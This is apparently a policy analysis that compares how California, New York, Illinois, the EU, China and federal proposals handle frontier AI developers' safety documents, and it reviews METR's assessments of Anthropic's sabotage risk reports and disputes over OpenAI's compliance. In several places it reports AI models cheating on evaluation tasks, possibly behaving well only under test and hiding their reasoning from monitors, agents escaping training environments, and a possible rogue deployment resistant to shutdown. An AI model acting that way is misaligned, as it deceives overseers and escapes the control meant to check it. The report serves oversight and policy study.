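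The EPA's list of chemicals had a similar gap, as it did not include the fertiliser that exploded at West, Texas. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so their laws have the same gap. California's governor had until 30 September to sign the year's bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still said that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

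### New York's new office

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to send their safety protocols to state officials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version contains neither provision and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

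The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same framework and model reports as California, and the framework must cover the same ten subjects. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the requirements identical, but their wording differs. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A court could take New York's wording to mean that a vague paragraph is not enough.

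The larger difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office, and the department sets each developer's share. They send the office summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless it agrees to a different schedule. The office can also make rules, and it may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. That requirement would bring New York closer to the EPA's Program.

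New York requires large developers of frontier models to register, but not to obtain a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials will know whom to call. The office has no power to refuse a statement because the models are unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

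### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois went further on verification with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an annual audit begin a year later.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
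|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
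| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes.

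The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work. This should expose a company that publishes a framework and ignores it. It is much less likely to expose a weak framework, because the auditor can truthfully report that a company complies if it has kept modest promises. American meat inspectors had the same problem when they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan.

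The payment rules address only part of the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. They protect the auditor's fee for this year's work, but the developer can hire a more lenient auditor next year. The law also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit.

State officials do not see everything the auditor writes. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access, the developer can still apply the redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has read the full evidence.

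Illinois still fits the submission model but adds a privately paid audit. No official has to respond to the audit, and it doesn't delay a release.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and attack.

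The framework and the model report come from the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 mentions neither document. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only this chapter. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, so non-signatories may face something closer to an examination than signatories do.

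In outline, a company that has signed must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold. It must complete its framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five working days to send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could therefore receive the framework for a developer's first such model only one working week before release.

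The model report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report and submit the full one up to 15 working days later. The company can release the model before the AI Office replies, or even before it submits the full report.

The EU report must contain more than the Californian one. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left, and under what foreseeable conditions this reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe its evaluations and safeguards and include any available reports from outside evaluators. This resembles a Seveso safety report, because the company has to make an argument that an expert can challenge. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may see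 only a summary.

A developer must send a model report once it places a model on the EU market. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research may never have to write one, although under the Code it should also assess risks during development. Californian officials may learn more about such models than European officials, since SB 53 requires regular summaries about internal use.

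### Europe's enforcement powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers over the most advanced models began on schedule. The EU's AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, did postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

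Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself if they are insufficient. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's highest penalty for one violation.

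On its AI Act help page, the European Commission says "technical compliance dialogues" are the AI Office's "first tool of choice". It says the Office has held them with developers since 2025 and will use its formal powers where they fall short. By early December 2026, the Office had apparently not fined a frontier developer or forced a model off the market, though it may have demanded documents without announcing it.

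These dialogues mean that officials are reading at least some of what companies send. But the AI Office has no deadline for responding to a model report, and unlike a Seveso authority, it doesn't have to tell the developer its conclusions. If a developer hears nothing, the office may have found nothing wrong or may not have read the report. The EU has therefore adopted the submission model, with much stronger powers to investigate and punish than any American state has.

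### China's "filing"

Chinese law distinguishes a filing, in which an agency records what a company tells it, from a licence, in which the agency decides whether the company may act. Rules from 2022, for example, require companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms within ten working days of starting the service.

The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The final text doesn't say that companies must finish these steps before launch, but officials have required them to.

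In China, the company assesses its own service and applies to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials examine the documents, test the model with their own questions, and can ask for changes. The application then goes to the national office. A company that passes gets a filing number and can open the service to the public. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the first batch of approvals. Several other Chinese companies launched chatbots the same day.

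The filing works more like approval, because the company can't lawfully launch its chatbot without it and an official decides whether to grant it. In offshore safety case terms, it is closer to acceptance, since the company stays legally responsible for what its chatbot produces. By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed. The authorities publish lists of the services that pass but not of those they reject, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate as they can for Australian safety cases.

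A 2024 technical document set out what the assessment covers, and a national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The company also has to check its training data for illegal material.

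| Test in the 2024 document | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company writes the question banks, which is one reason for officials to add their own questions. The third test is sensible because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test.

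The pass marks suit the listed risks. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer one time in ten can embarrass its maker and the government, but giving usable instructions for a biological weapon that often would be a disaster. The 2024 document includes an instruction to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but no test for them. A filing number is therefore good evidence that a company can control what its chatbot says about politics, but weak evidence that it can manage catastrophic risks.

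The measures also exclude research and internal use if a company doesn't offer the model to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can train and use a model internally without filing it.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

The most demanding American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It has not become law. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

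The department would test the models, including with simulated attacks, and report the results to the developers. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but the bill doesn't clearly require a good result. A new upper-tier chemical site in Britain is in a similar position. Unlike in any chemical or offshore regime, officials would get the product itself and not only a document about it. The department would also have 360 days to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

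A more recent proposal would rely on private auditors. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire to audit them. The developer would still be the customer, but an organisation that wrote lenient reports could lose its licence. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same threat, and it did not keep them honest. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of licensed verifiers would work in the state.

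The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override them. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

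In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought that federal legislation was unlikely soon and that the three states had in effect created a national standard. The same three states were still the ones to compare in late October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier*.

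All three state laws let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated that rule as at least roughly as strict. Illinois will designate a federal rule only if it also requires outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could end most of California's role by passing a pre-emption clause.

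### The laws by model

The table classifies each law by what happens to its main safety documents. None of the laws uses the pure record-keeping model, although the detailed evidence behind the published American documents mostly stays with the developer.

| Law, and its status in December 2026 | What the developer writes | Who receives it | Must an official judge it? | What has to wait? | Model |
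|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; in force | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries | The public; the state gets the summaries | No, only incident reports | Release waits for the developer to publish its report; internal use doesn't wait | Submission, mostly by publication |
| New York's RAISE Act; starts January 2027 | The same, plus a registration statement | The public; the new office gets the summaries and the statement | No, only incident reports | Release waits for the report; development, release and use wait for registration | Submission, mostly by publication |
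| Illinois's Act; starts January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly report by a paid auditor | The public; the state gets the summaries, the statement and the redacted audit | No; the auditor judges compliance | The same as in New York | Submission, with a third-party audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Framework and model reports | The AI Office, without redactions | No, but it can investigate, and it assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose | Release waits for at least an interim report, but not for a reply | Submission, with strong powers |
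| China's Interim Measures; in force since August 2023 | Security assessment and supporting files | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Public launch waits for a favourable decision; internal use doesn't wait | Acceptance in practice, mainly of content controls |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill; not law | Whatever the Department of Energy requests, including the model | The Department of Energy | It must test the model and report the results | Release waits until the developer takes part | Closest to examination |

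## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety documents found?

Officials in the United States and the European Union don't have to judge AI developers' safety documents, but a few outsiders have read some closely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published the most detailed reviews. Donors support its work, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but it can see a company's internal evidence only if the company agrees.

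### Anthropic's case that its models wouldn't sabotage it

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models it had already released. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote it as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose.

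Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 is one of the closest things in AI to a safety case. Anthropic went through nine ways that sabotage could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or tampering with the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complicated tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

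METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comments on Anthropic's argument rather than making a separate one. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review of it, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. Developers read these notes to look for trouble, but a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out and still act on it.

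Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error came to light because METR's question made Anthropic's staff check something they thought they knew. METR could not have found it by reading more carefully. At Geismar, nobody asked a question that made staff check what they thought they knew about the second reboiler.

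METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine dangers. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 might be able to pursue a bad goal without writing anything down, because training could have made the behaviour automatic. The model might also recognise tests and behave well only during them, a problem called evaluation awareness. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its results. These doubts did not change METR's conclusion, because Opus 4 was not capable enough for them to do so.

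Anthropic corrected many of the weaknesses that METR pointed out in early drafts. METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three, and its count of minor issues fell from 17 to nine.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee before publishing, whose account was consistent with the company's. One interview is limited evidence for a company of that size, so METR mostly had to trust Anthropic's factual answers.

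Readers of a redacted report can't judge what was removed. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and confirmed that the redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable. It also persuaded Anthropic to describe one piece of the withheld evidence in general terms.

### Agreement for reasons that weren't in the report

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in 2026, both about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers an updated argument about sabotage. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the danger that a model could take over scientific research, including AI research, and speed it up beyond anyone's control.

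| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of review | About ten weeks | About three weeks | About seven weeks |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written and spoken answers | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some monitoring results |
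| Anthropic's power over publication | Could check for confidential information | Could veto the review | Could veto the review |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with two major objections | Agreed, but only because of other evidence |
| Change after the review | Half of the significant issues gone | Two significant and six minor issues gone | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result |

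One of METR's objections to the updated sabotage report was that Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked both models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought it might also have missed more serious misbehaviour. METR marked itself "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from such an assessment.

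The other objection was to how Anthropic had established the limits of the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer showed where its limits were, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three had answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. The company contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

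METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told employees on the survey form that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and it followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it did not see the conversations.

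METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's original report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. With only the evidence in that report, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. METR agreed because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. In the sabotage review, METR had also written that it would be less confident without the model's first weeks of public use.

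An official who had to decide before release would have had no evidence from public use. Someone who read only METR's overall conclusions would also think the three documents were about equally good, even though METR's opinion of the evidence had fallen sharply.

Anthropic did not use its veto. METR reworded one point to protect confidential information. It wants future companies to be able to request redactions but not block a review. Anthropic had let METR mention publicly that each review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never been published.

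These reviews remain voluntary. When Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had not used its power to request an outside review, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Other outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's work on different risks, including MCNAIR, which examined the company's finding on chemical and biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1 and recommended new tests and independent risk assessments.

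### Four companies at once

In early 2026 METR also tried assessing companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

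The companies had no right to approve this report, but METR describes other ways they could influence it. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have revealed that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It wrote that its need for good working relationships affected these choices.

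Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, or which of the four manages its risks best. The pollution auditors in Gujarat could lose a fee if they upset a factory, and METR could similarly lose the access it needs for all its work of this kind.

In October 2026, after three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR reported gaps in its coverage, which OpenAI has since widened.

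### Grades for published frameworks

Outsiders can grade published frameworks without a company's permission. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas HSE has one for accidents at British chemical sites.

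The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses more than companies' safety documents. In December 2025 its panel of experts graded eight companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. The panel used public information and a questionnaire that not every company answered. The best overall grade was a C+ and the worst was a D-.

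These grades use the same criteria for every company, so it is easy to see which promises a company has left out. They are much weaker evidence of what companies do internally. A company would lose marks for a careful practice it hadn't written down, but would keep its score if it ignored a well-written framework.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own frameworks. The first accusation came in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high" under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide on releases. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

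OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

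Whichever reading is right, OpenAI explained the ambiguity in the report that announced the model's results. An official who had examined the framework earlier might have asked what the sentence meant before any results depended on the answer.

The second accusation, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released models in June, July and September without publishing any of these ratings. OpenAI had instead assessed them under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

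OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. Anyone can confirm that the ratings are missing from the published reports. Their absence doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff studied the risk privately. But OpenAI published its promise in May and had left the ratings out of three releases by September, so it either tracks its promises poorly or reads them very loosely.

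By early December 2026, California had apparently announced no finding on either accusation. In February the Attorney General's office had declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's public assurances would have given an outsider the wrong impression of how it managed its experiments.

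### The company behind the model

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions largely because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. A weak model would be fairly safe even in a badly run company, so METR's agreement is evidence about the model and only slight evidence about the management. Anthropic wrote in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion about automated research. That supports the conclusion about Mythos 5 but doesn't endorse how Anthropic manages risk.

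Anthropic's responses to METR's questions are better evidence of competence, because an organisation that could not find its own mistakes would have struggled to produce them. The company checked its claim about training and reported a result that weakened its argument. It also told METR that one of its experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems, and it corrected many weaknesses within weeks.

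Other findings are less favorable to Anthropic. Its first answer about training was wrong, and it miscounted the survey behind an important conclusion. METR raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Anthropic had only a few months to address it, and nobody may yet know how to solve the problem, so this is less clearly a failure to act than when American refineries left safety recommendations open for years.

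METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents also leave out much of what makes a company competent. They don't cover what happens when a safety team objects to a release, or whether engineers follow the written procedures when they are in a hurry. METR did ask whether any employee had reported concerns about the pilot report. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in relation to sabotage, which could mean that there were no violations or that people didn't report them.

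### How much access would an auditor need?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors can find carelessness but mostly rely on the company to be honest. Audits at the higher levels are also meant to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss |
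|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with some safeguards switched off; selected internal information; key staff | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test records; full safety cases; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
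| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; relevant internal messages; any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of computer hardware and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

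Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only the first was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be possible by mid-year, and the other two perhaps in 2027 if investment began soon.

The first level would reveal little about management, because the auditor studies one model and the decisions around it. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests, read records of who approved a release, and ask staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. An auditor with that access could find differences between the written system and actual practice, as a visitor to the Nimrod's home base could have done.

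METR's reviews of Anthropic fall between these levels. METR read the full argument and internal evidence, as a second-level auditor would, but it relied on Anthropic's answers for many facts. It also reviewed only the documents Anthropic chose to show it.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer under SB 53, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The supply of skilled auditors may be a bigger constraint than the cost.

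The proposal is weaker on who should pay for audits. It requires funding from someone other than the audited company only at the third level. Second-level auditors would have to disclose their terms, avoid depending on one customer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Similar rules did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a public-interest body that could check auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practical difficulties but might also gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

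Audits would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident when it happens, and using software to monitor smaller changes in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once the facts behind them changed.

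## Which model fits frontier AI developers?

Chemical plant regulators cover many sites, but most of those sites change little from year to year. A frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps ten companies, so it could read everything they write about safety. But what it read about their models could be out of date within months, so its opinion might come too late to matter.

### How AI developers differ from chemical plants

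The small number of frontier AI developers favours examination or acceptance. OSHA has too many plants to study a report from each, but a regulator with ten companies could study every report.

Frequent model changes count against requiring a regulator to accept safety documents. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Australia's offshore regulator has 90 days to respond to a new safety case. At that speed, Anthropic would have received an answer about the August model around when the November one appeared.

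Checks that start at release also come late, because a developer's staff can use a new model before then to write code and run experiments, with access to systems that customers don't have. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its training environment. A chemical tank becomes dangerous when the operator fills it, and the nearest equivalent for a model is the first day of internal use. This favours having safety documents submitted or examined before that day.

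AI has few settled engineering standards, which counts against approval. Aviation inspectors have a master list of equipment, but there is no equivalent list of safeguards for a frontier model. Examination works better here, because an assessor can find gaps in an argument without knowing the ideal design. Assessors will still miss some gaps, though, if they have nothing to compare the argument with.

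Some of the most useful documents describe how to get past a company's monitors, or what information an AI model can provide about making weapons. An agency that collected them from ten developers would be an obvious target for spies. The need for secrecy therefore favours the record-keeping model, in which developers keep the documents themselves.

Test results apply to one version of a model with one set of tools, and both may change within weeks. This is another reason for developers to keep records on their premises, as long as inspectors visit often enough to read them before they are out of date.

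These considerations conflict, and people who propose rules for frontier AI disagree largely about which of them matters most.

### Publication first

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended starting with transparency. The argument is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, so a law that required specific practices now would probably require some of the wrong ones. Published frameworks and incident reports are cheap, and they produce the knowledge that a stricter law would need. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach of the resulting bill, SB 53, "very light-touch".

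A company can publish a weak framework and still comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raises this objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Publication allowed outsiders to notice that OpenAI had left promised risk ratings out of three releases, but only after the models were out. Singer, one of the California report's lead authors, now wants the state to get much better at checking what companies tell it.

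Supporters of transparency also disagree about which companies a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that it should cover large developers, whatever models they have. The California report cautions against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they could miss important companies. It said the amount of computing used in training might be the most attractive threshold, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

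Recent events support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulators could use computing power to track AI progress only while scale drove that progress. 机器之心 reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, so it may miss some of the world's most capable models, depending on how one counts the computing power used to adjust a model after its initial training. A threshold based on spending or revenue would easily cover Anthropic but could miss a small company with a dangerous model, so a law could use both kinds of threshold.

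### Making the developer prove its case

In 2024 Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Affirmative Safety* that a developer should have to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour and inner workings, how the developer trained it, and how the developer manages security and emergencies. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues explained how developers could put such evidence into a safety case, which they thought both companies and governments could use.

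In a safety case, the developer must explain why its tests are good enough, which gives a sceptical reader an argument to challenge. METR's question about Anthropic's training showed how useful this can be. Safety cases also suit a field without settled standards, because developers can use any method they can defend.

Nobody yet knows how to make some of the arguments that a safety case would need. METR agreed with Anthropic largely because the models' abilities were limited. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would hold against the model, or that the model has no dangerous goals. In 2025 Buhl, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and three colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They listed problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. A regulator that insisted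 on a convincing case today might therefore have to refuse the strongest models. Some supporters of safety cases would welcome that result, but a legislature should know that by imposing such a requirement it is deciding whether the technology should be built.

Licensing also lets an official refuse permission before the company acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is usually credited with the idea of licensing frontier models, although it treated licensing as one option alongside safety standards, registration and supervision. Its authors have since taken different approaches. Markus Anderljung helped to lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires reports but not prior approval. Miles Brundage now promotes independent audits, and Gillian Hadfield wants governments to license private regulators.

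The case for a licence is strongest for steps that can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because a later fine would not recover the copies. Critics reply that nobody has written a test for officials to apply, and that large companies with many lawyers would get a licence more easily than smaller rivals would.

American developers may already face some of the disadvantages of licensing, even without a licensing law. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, a company has to satisfy officials without knowing what they require, and the public can't tell whether the officials are stopping the right models.

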